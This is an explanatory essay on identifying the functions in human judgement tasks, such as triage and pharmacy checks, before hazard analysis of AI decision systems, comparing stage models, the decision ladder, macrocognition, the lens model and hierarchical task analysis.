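# Identifying the functions in a human judgement task before modelling the hazards of an AI system

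## What counts as a function in a judgement task, and why hazard analysis depends on the list

Hazard analysis means working out, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm and what its design must do to prevent that. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and analysts now also do it for AI systems that make or support decisions previously left to people, such as which patient a doctor sees first or whether an unusual dose is safe. They often start by listing what the person who makes the decision today achieves. They then ask how a machine could fail to achieve each item, and turn the answers into design requirements. A mistake in the list therefore affects both the failures they consider and the requirements they write.

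In a judgement task, a person weighs incomplete information to reach an assessment or a choice that no fixed rule settles. Deciding whether a feverish child can safely go home is a judgement task, but adding up a column of figures is not, because fixed rules determine the answer.

### Functions, steps and hazards

A function is what someone or something must achieve for the task to succeed. Analysts describe it by its purpose and leave open who does it and how. A task step is an action or operation, listed in the order in which the person carries it out. The NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, follows this practice in its guidance on human factors in reactor design, which often describes a safety function such as "reactivity control" without naming the plant systems involved or the split of work between operators and machines. That split comes later and is called function allocation. Hollnagel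 (2018) takes a similar approach in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which models work as a set of linked functions whose performance varies. He asks analysts to write each function as a verb phrase, such as "to diagnose a patient".

A function is different from a step, because one step can serve several functions. In an invented example, a doctor telephones a hospital pharmacy with an order, and the pharmacist reads it back aloud. Reading it back serves at least two functions: it confirms that the pharmacist heard the order correctly, and it gives the doctor another chance to notice a slip. If the hospital replaces the call with an electronic form, the risk of mishearing disappears, but so does the doctor's extra chance, unless somebody designs a substitute, such as a screen that shows the order again and waits for confirmation. An analyst who had listed only the step "read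 the order back" would probably have removed it as obsolete.

How finely to divide the work is partly a matter of choice. Hollnagel gives "to triage a patient" as an example of a human function (triage means sorting patients by urgency). That entry may suit a hospital manager, but it doesn't help an analyst who is about to automate triage, because it names the whole job. The NRC treats functions as a hierarchy, with ensuring safety at the top, removing heat from the reactor below it, and a single relief valve at the bottom.

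Decomposition means dividing a task into its component functions and the links between them. Psychologists' stage models of judgement are one starting point. *Identifying hazards*, a University of York guide for people who assess robots and autonomous systems in healthcare, argues for fine detail because some interactions appear only at that level, though each further layer presumably yields less. *A FRAM Glossary* (2016) recommends continuing until the analyst can explain any variation in every function, which is a demanding standard for skilled judgement.

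The NRC's *Draft Research Information Letter 1101* (2013), which the regulator wrote for its reviewers of digital safety systems, defines a hazard as "potential for harm". Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the engineer Nancy Leveson's narrower definition, a state of the system that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in its surroundings. The narrower definition is more useful for design because designers can usually do something about the state of their system and much less about its surroundings. In the pharmacy, one hazard is that an order for ten times the intended dose has gone out and nobody will check it again, but whether it harms a patient depends on the drug, the patient and luck.

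A hazard model is a structured account of how a system could reach such states, and analysts use it to derive safety requirements. Dobbe notes that these requirements are typically constraints on the system's design or operation. He also wants analysts to include the people who use the system within its boundary. In his example, developers can tune crime-prediction software for fairness, but officers still use their discretion and arrest more people in neighbourhoods they already over-police, which produces the training data for the next version. A hazard model of the software alone leaves out the officers' judgement.

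### Why analysts start from the person

An analyst begins with the person rather than the software's specification because people do more than their job descriptions ask, and some of the extra work keeps others safe. Hollnagel argues that this happens because nobody can specify work completely, so people adjust what they do when time runs short, information is missing or demands conflict. Their adjustments are approximate and nearly always good enough, but occasionally they are not. On this view, the same habits of adjustment produce both uneventful days and accidents, so an analyst who studies only past failures learns little about what normally prevents them.

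The York guide applies this thinking to automation, using the example of a hospital whose official rules forbid spoken medication orders and require every prescription to be complete. A new system could enforce both rules without exception. The guide predicts that patients might then wait longer for medicine, and that staff might work around the system or stop using it, because what looked like rule-breaking had been keeping treatment moving. This is a reasoned warning, and the guide gives no figures for how often it happens. Some informal habits don't protect anyone and only compensate for a badly designed form or a slow computer, so a new system can drop them without loss. The analyst has to ask what each habit achieves to tell the two kinds apart.

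Unwritten work tends to matter most in unusual cases. A procedure sorts cases into categories, and the person at the desk deals with the one that fits none of them. When a machine replaces that person, the unwritten work stops, because nobody knew there was anything to reassign. The NRC also warns that a modification may affect how well staff perform functions that seem unrelated to it.

A list of the functions the human already performs is incomplete, because automation creates new ones. Staff must monitor the automatic system, detect when it degrades, and take over manually, and the NRC tells designers to count these functions among the staff's responsibilities.

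### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Ergonomists have distinguished between the job as written and the job as done since the 1950s. *A FRAM Glossary* traces the distinction to French ergonomics, which separated the *tâche*, the formal description of a job such as taking a blood sample, from the *activité*, the way people do that job in practice. Safety researchers now speak of work-as-imagined, the job as procedures and managers describe it, and work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues (2022) use the first term for written rules and guidelines and the second for daily practice in *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward*.

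An analyst listing functions can treat a difference between the written version of a task and the practice as a reason to ask a question, without assuming that the written version is correct. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams frame the two concepts so that an analyst can compare them without declaring either one right. In a 2017 article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, Hollnagel adds that people who take work-as-imagined for granted see only deviations from it, and usually notice only those that run in one direction. It is also a mistake to assume that whatever experienced staff do must be wise, because staff skip checks that they ought to make. The answer to the analyst's question may therefore favour the rulebook.

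Steven Shorrock distinguishes four varieties of human work: work-as-imagined, work-as-prescribed (what the rules lay down), work-as-disclosed (what people tell others about their work) and work-as-done. Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work* applies this scheme to healthcare. An analyst who relies on interviews is collecting work-as-disclosed, which can differ from work-as-done even when everybody is honest.

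### How a list goes wrong

An omission is a function that the person performs but the analyst leaves off the list. Omissions occur even in trivial tasks. Hollnagel asks readers to rewrite the instructions on a pot of instant noodles as functions, then look for any that are missing because everybody takes them for granted. The instructions on the lid include pouring in boiling water but not boiling it.

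A function is misidentified when the list gives it the wrong purpose, inputs, boundaries or performer. A misidentification may well be harder to catch than an omission, because a reviewer looking for gaps will see that the function is already listed. The invented pharmacy can illustrate each form of misidentification.

An analyst may get the purpose of a function wrong. If the analyst lists the purpose of the read-back as "to keep a record of the order", the new software will log every order but catch no slips. The analyst may also merge two functions. "To check the order" could cover both checking that the dose is in the normal range and checking that the drug suits the patient. The analyst then asks what happens if the check fails, but never considers a system that passes a normal dose of an unsuitable drug.

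Splitting one function in two causes a different problem. Suppose that each test result changes the pharmacist's idea of the dose, and that idea determines which result she looks up next. A list that separates "to retrieve test results" from "to set the dose" encourages a design with two modules, each of which can meet its specification even though the back-and-forth between them is lost. Leveson and Thomas (2018) state in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same alone as they do within the whole, a condition that this split violates.

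Identifying the wrong performer is a subtler error, because a function's description deliberately omits who performs it. The analyst still needs to know who performs each function today, because that determines which functions are lost when a person leaves. Suppose the procedure makes the doctor responsible for checking allergies, but at night the pharmacist does it because she has the records open. An analyst who credits the doctor will wrongly conclude that automating the pharmacist's job won't affect the allergy check.

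Finally, the list may contain an official reason instead of the real one. The pharmacist rings doctors back when they sound unsure, but she says that she rings back about large doses because policy requires it. The analyst has correctly identified the purpose, which is to catch errors, but has missed the cue, the information she uses to make her judgement. A system built on the official reason will query every large dose and let through small doses that the doctor sounded unsure about.

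### From the list to the safety requirements

Analysts move from a task to its functions, from each function to the ways it could deviate, and from the dangerous deviations to requirements. In the pharmacy, the task is to supply medicines that doctors order by telephone. One function is to give the doctor another chance to notice a slip. A possible deviation is that the chance comes too late, after the medicine has left the building. This leads almost directly to the requirement that the system must display the order and hold it until the doctor confirms it.

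The NRC asks for similar detail on each high-level function in a reactor. Designers must state its purpose, the conditions that show it is needed, and the signs that it is available, is operating, is achieving its purpose and can stop.

Each step in this chain builds on the one before. If the list lacks the doctor's extra chance, nobody asks what happens when it comes late, writes a requirement for it or tests for it. The documents still look complete, because every function on the list has its deviations and every dangerous deviation has its requirement. An auditor can compare each document with the one before it and find nothing wrong. To find the gap, the auditor would have to compare the list with what happens in the pharmacy.

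*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) makes the same point with an aircraft. A hypothetical analyst lists four functions: providing aerodynamic performance, controlling the trajectory, controlling the aircraft's energy and providing a suitable environment. A functional hazard assessment then supposes that each of these fails. The analyst has forgotten that the aircraft must also give indications to its crew, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the omission. Thomas teaches a competing method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and chose the example to show its advantages, but the point holds whichever method is better.

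The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how such a gap can go unnoticed. According to Leveson and Thomas, the lander's legs carried sensitive sensors that detected touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not include them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. Other engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every component met its specification. The case did not involve human judgement, but a missing function would go unnoticed in the same way as the missing requirement.

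Regulators recognise that identifying functions, the first step, is a weak point in hazard analysis. The NRC's 2013 draft letter lists incorrect decomposition of safety functions as a contributor to hazards in its own right, and the NRC's human factors guidance tells designers to verify that they have identified every high-level function needed for safe operation. The guidance has reactor designers compare their functions with those of earlier plants. An analyst of a judgement task seldom has such a reference, because much of the work is mental.

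Leveson and Thomas doubt that even a complete list would be enough. They argue that decomposition assumes parts operate independently and do not affect one another through feedback, and that complex systems break both assumptions. STPA therefore starts from a model of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Building this model usefully forces the analyst to ask how each controller learns the state of the thing it controls, but somebody still has to know the answer. If a person gets vital feedback in a way that no document records, an analyst can leave it out of a control diagram as easily as out of a list.

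### An illustration: the triage nurse

In this invented example, a nurse at the front desk of a busy emergency department decides who is seen first. People arrive with chest pain, cut hands, feverish babies and complaints they find hard to describe. The nurse talks to each person for a few minutes, takes some measurements and assigns a level of urgency. The hospital's written procedure covers the assessment on arrival and the order in which doctors call patients in, and it ends when the patient sits down to wait.

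Between arrivals, the nurse also watches the waiting room, which the desk faces. One evening the nurse notices that a man with stomach pain, who had been chatting to his wife, has gone quiet and grey. The nurse walks over, speaks to him and moves him to the front of the queue. Watching the waiting room is not in the procedure, and the nurse has done it for so many years that they would probably not think to include it in a description of the job.

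The hospital now plans to give the decision to an AI system, which will read the arrival form and the measurements and put the patients in order. To find out what the system must do, a safety analyst has the written procedure, a meeting with the department's manager and an hour with the nurse.

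## Theories of judgement and the functions they predict

Psychologists and engineers have proposed many theories of how people judge, and an analyst describing the triage nurse's work can use most of them as a list of functions. The analyst takes the theory's terms as headings and fills them in from the procedure and the interview. This can turn up functions that the nurse would not have mentioned unprompted, but it also determines what the analyst will look for. If the theory treats judgement as starting when information arrives, the analyst will ask what information arrives, the nurse will describe the arrival form, and the waiting room will probably never come up.

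### Stage models

A stage model divides judgement into successive phases, from taking in information to acting on it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At the triage desk, the nurse acquires information by talking to the patient and taking a temperature, analyses it by working out what might be wrong, selects a level of urgency, and implements the choice by entering it in the queue. A designer could fully automate the temperature reading and leave the choice of urgency to the nurse.

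The four classes also resemble the sequence "sense, understand, decide, act" that engineers use for machines, so an analyst can describe the person and the system in similar terms. But Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination. Coordination is not one of their four classes, so an analyst who uses the classes as headings has to consider those demands separately.

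IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context) is a more elaborate stage model. Chang and Mosleh (2007) introduced it in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response* to predict how a nuclear control room crew would respond during an accident, including emotionally and physically. The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) describes its three phases. In the information phase, an operator filters, groups and prioritises incoming information, largely automatically and without drawing conclusions. In the decision phase, the operator diagnoses the situation and plans a response. In the action phase, the operator carries out the plan, which can involve speaking to a colleague as well as turning a switch. The operator's mental state affects all three phases and changes with their results.

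Each phase can contain smaller loops of the same kind. Suppose the triage nurse reads a pulse of 38 from a patient who looks well, decides that the finger clip has slipped, and takes the pulse again. This all happens within the information phase, but it includes a decision and an action. An analyst who stops at the top level will list "to obtain the pulse" and miss the function of checking whether the reading is right. A system built from that list may pass a false reading to a decision stage that is working correctly.

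IDAC's rule for assigning errors makes this gap easier to overlook. To keep the categories separate, an analyst who examines the decision phase assumes that the information phase succeeded, because otherwise the error would belong to the information phase. But experienced people often decide in ways that protect them against bad information, and an analyst who assumes the information is good has no reason to list that protection.

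IDAC covers teamwork better than the four classes do. Crew members act as decision maker, action taker or consultant, and they monitor one another's performance, correct errors and redistribute work.

Timing is harder to fit into a stage model. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. Software that predicts from that moment alone gives both the same answer, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A list of stages that runs once per patient makes this design look natural, though a stage model doesn't require it. The nurse who noticed the man with stomach pain was comparing him with how he had looked earlier. An analyst who lists a single pass from information to action will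 leave out that comparison.

Stage models have weak support as descriptions of how people think. The NRC traces the serial approach to a comparison between minds and computers that was popular in the 1970s and 1980s, and reports that later research found much parallel and circular processing. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that automation models based on information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They call the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating.

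*A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, a University of Maryland dissertation, makes the more modest claim that a simulation based on IDAC "shows promise" for predicting situations that might lead crews into error. Outside the nuclear field, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, combine IDAC with a version of STPA to derive safety constraints for autonomous ships.

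### The decision ladder

*The human data processor as a system component* (Rasmussen, 1974) contains early parts of what became the decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing that something needs doing and doing it. On the left side, which covers analysis, a person notices a need for action, observes, and identifies the state of affairs. At the top, they work out what that state could lead to, weigh the possible outcomes against their goals and choose a target. On the right side, which covers planning, they choose a task that will reach the target, work out a procedure and carry it out. A nurse might go through every step for a patient whose symptoms fit no pattern.

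Experts often skip steps. When the nurse saw that the man had gone grey, they moved from observing to acting without first naming an illness. If a patient has crushing chest pain, the nurse may identify a likely heart attack and go straight to the hospital's standard task for it. The nurse doesn't need to weigh up goals, because whoever wrote the standard has already done that.

The steps that an expert skips also matter to a hazard analyst. The nurse can return to the full sequence when a shortcut doesn't fit, but has to recognise when that is. A system trained on the nurse's past decisions may learn the shortcuts, because they work in routine cases, and have no other method for the remaining cases. An analyst who has drawn the ladder can point to each shortcut and ask the nurse what would make them abandon it. The answer is likely to be a function that the written procedure omits.

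An Australian report, *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2010), distinguishes two models that analysts could easily confuse. According to the report, the recognition-primed decision model describes one strategy that experts use, in which they recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind and the recognition suggests what to do. The report treats the decision ladder as a tool for analysing what needs to be done, regardless of how or by whom, which is very close to the definition of a function. The distinction matters for design because, as the report notes, decision support also has to work in situations that are new to experienced staff, where there may be nothing to recognise.

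The ladder is more likely than a stage model to lead the analyst to consider the waiting room, because it has a separate rung for becoming alert. If the analyst asks how the nurse first notices that somebody needs attention, the nurse may well mention watching people's faces. The rung for weighing outcomes against goals also brings values into the analysis. In triage, somebody has to choose between helping the sickest person first and keeping the queue moving.

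The ladder still represents teamwork and timing poorly. An analyst can draw one for each person, but the rungs do not show who tells whom what. The rungs also give the order of the steps but not their timing. The nurse has to look round the waiting room every few minutes, but a system that looked only once an hour would fill the same rung.

The ladder came out of fieldwork. Hollnagel classes it as a theory that generalises from observations rather than starting from axioms about rational choice. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) bases its wider framework on years of studies in process plants, electronic maintenance workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. This is good reason to expect the rungs to appear in real work, though it doesn't show that the set is complete. The shortcuts make the ladder hard to refute, because an analyst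 can draw almost any sequence of activity as a path across it. That weakness is tolerable in a checklist but would be serious in a theory meant to predict what people will do.

### Macrocognitive functions

Macrocognition means thinking as it happens in real work, where experienced people make complex, high-stakes decisions quickly. According to the NRC, Cacciabue and Hollnagel coined the term in 1995 to contrast such thinking with what psychologists study in laboratories. Researchers have since drawn up several lists of macrocognitive functions. Gary Klein's group proposed six in 2003 and said they meant the list to encourage research, not to be official. Patterson and Hoffman adapted it in 2012 for space shuttle missions. The NRC produced its own list for human reliability analysis, the part of nuclear risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to make errors. In *Gastroscopy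 for dyspepsia* (2023), Barber, Crick and colleagues used another version to analyse interviews with doctors.

| Purpose | Klein's group, 2003 | Patterson and Hoffman, 2012 | NRC, 2016 | Barber and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Problem detection | Detecting problems | Detecting and noticing | Monitoring and problem detection |
| Understanding | Sensemaking and situation assessment | Sensemaking | Understanding and sensemaking | Sensemaking and learning |
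| Choosing | Naturalistic decision-making | Deciding | Decision-making | Decision making |
| Planning | Planning; adaptation and replanning | Replanning | Part of decision-making | Planning and replanning |
| Acting | Not listed | Not listed | Action | Not listed |
| Working together | Coordination | Coordinating | Teamwork | Coordinating |
| Handling uncertainty | Not a separate function | Not a separate function | Not a separate function | Managing the unknown, unclear, unexpected and irregular |

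Several of these functions have no equivalent among the four stages. Detecting problems means noticing that events may be taking an unexpected turn, as the nurse did in the waiting room. Replanning means adapting when the situation or the goals change, such as when two ambulances arrive and the order the nurse has given the queue no longer makes sense. Managing uncertainty includes preparing fallbacks as well as estimating risks. For example, a nurse who can't tell whether a headache is serious may seat the patient within view of the desk as a safety measure.

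For sensemaking, the NRC relies on a theory by Klein and others in which people fit incoming data into a frame, meaning a story or mental model that explains the data. The data suggest the frame, and the frame determines which data people look for and attend to. The NRC derives three sources of failure from this theory: wrong data, a wrong frame, or a failure to put the two together. Each suggests a hazard for the triage system. It may have no information about the man's colour. It may have classed him as a case of indigestion, so that nothing prompts another look. Or a new blood pressure reading may be added to his record without changing his place in the queue.

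The NRC team reviewed thousands of papers and reports and organised the findings as a tree for each function. Each tree runs from the function to the immediate causes of failure, then to the mental processes behind them, and finally to influences such as time pressure or a poor display. The trees therefore give an analyst possible deviations as well as headings. The team says it inferred many of the links itself, using expert judgement. It also concentrated on trained crews who follow procedures in a control room, and covered distributed decision-making only lightly. A triage desk differs from a control room in most of these respects.

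The NRC has itself changed the list. In a later method, IDHEAS-ECA, it replaced teamwork with coordination between teams. Chang and Xing, two NRC researchers, describe a related general method that builds on the same 2016 review but has four macrocognitive functions instead of five. These differences show that the people who write a method decide how many functions to list, and an analyst who picks a version adopts their decision. They don't show that any version is wrong.

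The interviews with doctors show that even a broad list of functions can leave some out. Barber and colleagues interviewed eight family doctors and four gastroenterologists in Alberta, Canada, about patients aged 18 to 60 with indigestion but no clear alarm symptoms. Several guidelines discourage gastroscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, for these patients because it rarely finds anything doctors can act on. The doctors were trying to rule out serious disease, but they also wanted to reassure patients, keep good relationships with them and save the health system money. The gastroenterologists also wanted to support their colleagues in family practice. One of them described a family doctor's referral as the doctor's own cry for help.

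None of the six headings would have led an analyst to expect "to reassure the patient" or "to relieve a colleague". The researchers found these purposes because they looked separately for what drove each decision. An AI system that accepted referrals only when disease was likely would follow the guidelines more closely and remove the reassurance. A hospital might decide that this reassurance isn't worth a gastroscopy, but it can only make that decision if somebody has listed the function.

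Macrocognitive lists are strong on problem finding and teamwork but weak on values. Their categories are also so broad that an analyst can write down "sensemaking", feel that the entry is complete, and never find out which cues the nurse used. The interviews show that researchers can sort doctors' accounts under these six headings, but not that the headings are complete, because the sorting would fill all six even if others were missing.

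### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. A nurse can't see directly how ill a patient is, so she or he infers it from cues such as pulse, colour and the way the patient describes the pain. Some cues are more strongly connected with the illness than others, and the nurse gives each one some weight. An analyst who uses this model lists cues and their weights instead of activities. The analyst can then derive the functions from the cues, because somebody or something must obtain each cue and give it roughly the weight it deserves.

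To apply the model, the analyst needs many cases. Suppose that the hospital has records of 200 triage patients. Each record gives four cues (age, pulse, temperature and a pain score), the nurse's urgency rating, and a score for how urgent the case turned out to be, which researchers call the criterion. The analyst fits two linear regressions to the same four cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the nurse's rating. A linear regression gives each cue a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the lens model equation then splits the nurse's accuracy into two parts:

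rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every symbol stands for a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

- rₐ, known as achievement, is the correlation between the nurse's ratings and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the regression's predictions of it. It measures how well a fixed weighting of the four cues can predict urgency.
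- Rₛ is the correlation between the nurse's ratings and the regression's predictions of them. It measures how closely the nurse sticks to a fixed weighting.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It measures how well the nurse's weighting matches the best one.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A residual is what remains of a criterion score or a rating after the analyst subtracts the prediction.

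The equation holds because, in the cases used to fit a least-squares regression, the residuals are uncorrelated with the cues and with any weighted sum of them. Each criterion score is a prediction plus a residual, and so is each rating. The terms that pair a prediction with a residual are zero, so the covariance between the criterion and the ratings is the covariance between their predictions plus the covariance between their residuals. Predictions account for a share Rₑ² of the variance in the criterion and Rₛ² of the variance in the ratings, and residuals account for the remaining 1 − Rₑ² and 1 − Rₛ². Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the criterion and the ratings therefore gives the two terms above.

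If Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0.3, the first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Since √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 and √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.714, the second term is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.714 ≈ 0.129. The nurse's achievement is about 0.63, compared with 0.50 without the second term.

A positive C means that when patients were sicker than the four cues suggested, the nurse tended to rate them as more urgent than the nurse's usual weighting would imply. One possible reason is that the nurse used a valid cue that isn't among the four, such as the colour of the patient's face. Another is that the nurse used the listed cues in a way that fixed weights can't represent. For example, a fast pulse might worry the nurse in a calm adult but hardly at all in a screaming toddler. The analyst can't distinguish these explanations from C alone, but can pick out the patients for whom both residuals are large and positive and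 ask the nurse what was different about them.

C can also mislead. With 200 cases, a value of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.42, but with 30 cases the interval includes zero. The nurse's rating may also influence the criterion, for instance if patients rated urgent get more tests and doctors judge urgency from those tests. A C near zero does not prove that the list of cues is complete. If grey patients usually have a fast pulse, the pulse term in the regression will include much of what the nurse learned from the colour. And a cue that matters in only two cases out of 200 barely changes a correlation, even if both patients would have died had the nurse missed it.

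With the same numbers, suppose that the hospital replaces the nurse with a model that uses the nurse's own fitted weights. The model's output correlates with the criterion at G·Rₑ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is higher than the nurse's 0.63. The model is more accurate because it applies the weights consistently, and this gains more accuracy than is lost by leaving out the nurse's extra knowledge. A test of average accuracy would favour the replacement, although it can no longer respond to the grey face. A hazard analyst therefore has to check which patients the model gets wrong, as well as how many.

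The equation is algebra, so it holds for any set of cases with this structure and needs no experiment. A close fit doesn't show that a weighted sum describes how the nurse thinks, because different ways of thinking can produce similar ratings. The fitted weights have the advantage of coming from what the nurse did, and they may differ from the weights the nurse would state.

An analyst who relied only on the lens model would miss a lot. The records contain only judgements that somebody wrote down, so they leave out problem finding. For example, the man in the waiting room already had his rating, and noticing him again didn't add a new case to the data. The model includes change over time only if the analyst adds it as a cue, and a colleague's contribution only if the data reflect it. Values enter through the choice of criterion. A correlation also gives no extra weight to leaving a heart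 attack patient in the queue, which any hospital would consider worse than rushing a patient with a sprained ankle.

### Whether a judgement can be divided at all

Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study how experienced people decide in real and often urgent conditions. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects models and methods from the field. On this view, a list of functions divides something that happens as a whole. The nurse recognised that the man was very ill in a single act, rather than first noting his colour, then analysing it, then choosing. The nurse saw the colour partly because they already had a sense of how he ought to look. Patterson and Hoffman make a similar point when they draw their five functions as overlapping circles. On their account, detecting a problem already involves understanding the information, deciding whether it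 matters and adapting the plan.

Sokol and colleagues make a related complaint about medical AI. They argue that developers pick narrowly defined prediction tasks largely because the data are available and the results are easy to evaluate, then offer doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctors' own judgement. They want designers to start from how clinicians reason together over the course of an illness.

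Defenders of decomposition can reply that an analyst can list functions without adopting a theory of how the mind is organised. Two functions can be distinct even if a person performs both in one glance. The Australian comparison supports this reply, since it treats the ladder as an account of what needs to be done and recognition as one way of doing it. The NRC similarly accepts that its five functions overlap and run in parallel, but separates them because each can lead to its own types of error. A hazard analyst needs little more than this to ask what happens if nobody notices the man's change of colour, and what happens if somebody notices but doesn't consider it important, whether or not these are separate events in the nurse's head.

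The reply justifies listing the functions, but it doesn't by itself justify giving each one its own module. That design relies on Leveson and Thomas's condition that parts behave the same alone as together. If frames determine which data people notice, then noticing and understanding don't meet this condition. The analyst should therefore record the links between such functions and ask for tests that cover them together.

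How much this matters probably depends on the task. Sokol and colleagues list classifying skin cancer and detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes among the successes of medical AI, and note that these are self-contained tasks whose wider context designers can often ignore. They contrast these tasks with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors recognise by a change in the patient and have to manage as it develops. Triage seems closer to sepsis. A doctor can act on a report that a tissue sample contains cancer cells without ever having met the specialist who wrote it, but the nurse at the front desk would find it much harder to write down what was wrong with the man in the waiting room for a colleague who hadn't seen him an hour earlier.

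## Task analysis, walkthroughs and functional models

A theory of judgement gives an analyst headings but no procedure for filling them in, so analysts borrow methods from other fields. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) comes from industrial training, SHERPA from nuclear safety, the cognitive walkthrough from software testing and FRAM from accident analysis. These methods start from different kinds of information, which affects which functions the analyst identifies.

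### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett and his colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Automation had made the work less physical and more mental, so the older time-and-motion studies, which recorded workers' movements, could not describe it. Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the method starts from goals instead of activities because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes. A list of what someone did on one occasion can mislead an analyst who doesn't know what the actions were for.

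A goal in HTA is a state of affairs that somebody could check. The analyst divides it into subgoals and describes each one as an operation with three parts: the input (the circumstances that make the goal active), the action, and the feedback that indicates success. For the triage nurse's subgoal of having a reliable pulse reading, the input is a patient at the desk, the action is putting a clip on the patient's finger, and the feedback is a steady number that fits how the patient looks. Describing the feedback brings in the nurse's check for a slipped clip, which an entry such as "take the pulse" would leave out. Annett says analysts commonly underestimate feedback problems, possibly because they write "do x" instead of "achieve state x".

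A plan states when to pursue each subgoal. Many plans are fixed sequences, but others are rules for choosing what to do. In a supermarket checkout analysis that Annett reproduces, for example, the cashier cleans the conveyor only if something spills. A plan can also require people to pursue several goals at once. Annett's example is a warship's anti-submarine team, which must keep scanning for new threats while it classifies those already found. A nurse who registers arrivals while watching the waiting room follows the same kind of plan, so HTA can represent that work if the analyst knows about it.

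Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty (2013) set out the core of the procedure as a loop in their *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart*. The analyst states the goal, lists the operations beneath it and writes the plan. If these do not adequately redescribe the goal, the analyst revises them. The analyst then decides whether to divide each operation further. Annett adds steps before and after this loop. Before starting, the analyst decides what the analysis is for and gets the people concerned to agree on the goals. Afterwards, the analyst shows them the draft and corrects it until they report no more misinterpretations or omissions.

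The analysis can draw on almost any source, including manuals, interviews, observation, accident records and simulations. Annett recommends using as many independent sources as possible. He often prefers to begin by interviewing experts, since an observer may see little of the uncommon events that matter most. But experts don't always know what they rely on. In one case Annett witnessed, skilled operators were unclear about which cues they used for an important decision. Investigators ran an experiment that blocked some of the information and found that the operators were unconsciously listening to the machinery, not looking at the product.

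HTA checks for omissions by requiring that the operations under a goal cover the whole goal without overlapping. This is useful, but the analyst compares the operations with the goal as somebody has worded it, and the wording may leave out part of the work. An analyst can also catch some omissions more simply, by looking for actions that come in pairs. *Task Analysis* (Dix, Finlay and colleagues, 1993) gives an HTA for making tea in which somebody turns off the gas without ever having turned it on. This check would not reveal that watching a waiting room had been left out, because no other action on the list is paired with it.

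Annett insists that HTA is analysis and not mere description, because its purpose is to find sources of failure and propose remedies. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), classes it as "primarily descriptive instead of analytical". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Annett also says that HTA has no diagnostic categories of its own and that analysts must supply them. This is one reason analysts often combine HTA with other methods. Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006) includes error prediction and the allocation of functions among HTA's uses. More recently, in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) use HTA to divide the work that people and robots share, then apply HAZOP, a method that uses prompts such as "no" and "late"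 to find deviations, and rate the resulting risks. They demonstrated the technique on a simulated assembly workstation, so its performance in a real one is still unknown.

### When to stop dividing

An analyst could divide operations indefinitely, so Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost, p × c, is acceptably low. Suppose the analyst measures c in hours of harmful delay. The nurse enters the wrong urgency level for one patient in 1,000, with an average delay of one hour, so p × c is 0.001 hours per patient. The nurse chooses the wrong level for one patient in 50, with an average delay of two hours, so p × c is 0.04. If the hospital accepts up to 0.01 hours per patient, the analyst stops dividing the data entry but divides the choice further. Annett concedes that p and c are often only estimates.

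This reasoning comes from Alphonse Chapanis, an engineering psychologist who treated a system's total error as the sum of the errors of its parts. If those errors are uncorrelated, their variances add. Three parts whose errors have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 give a total variance of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Eliminating both small errors reduces the total to 9, while halving the large one reduces it to 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25. It is therefore better to work on the largest source of error and ignore the rest.

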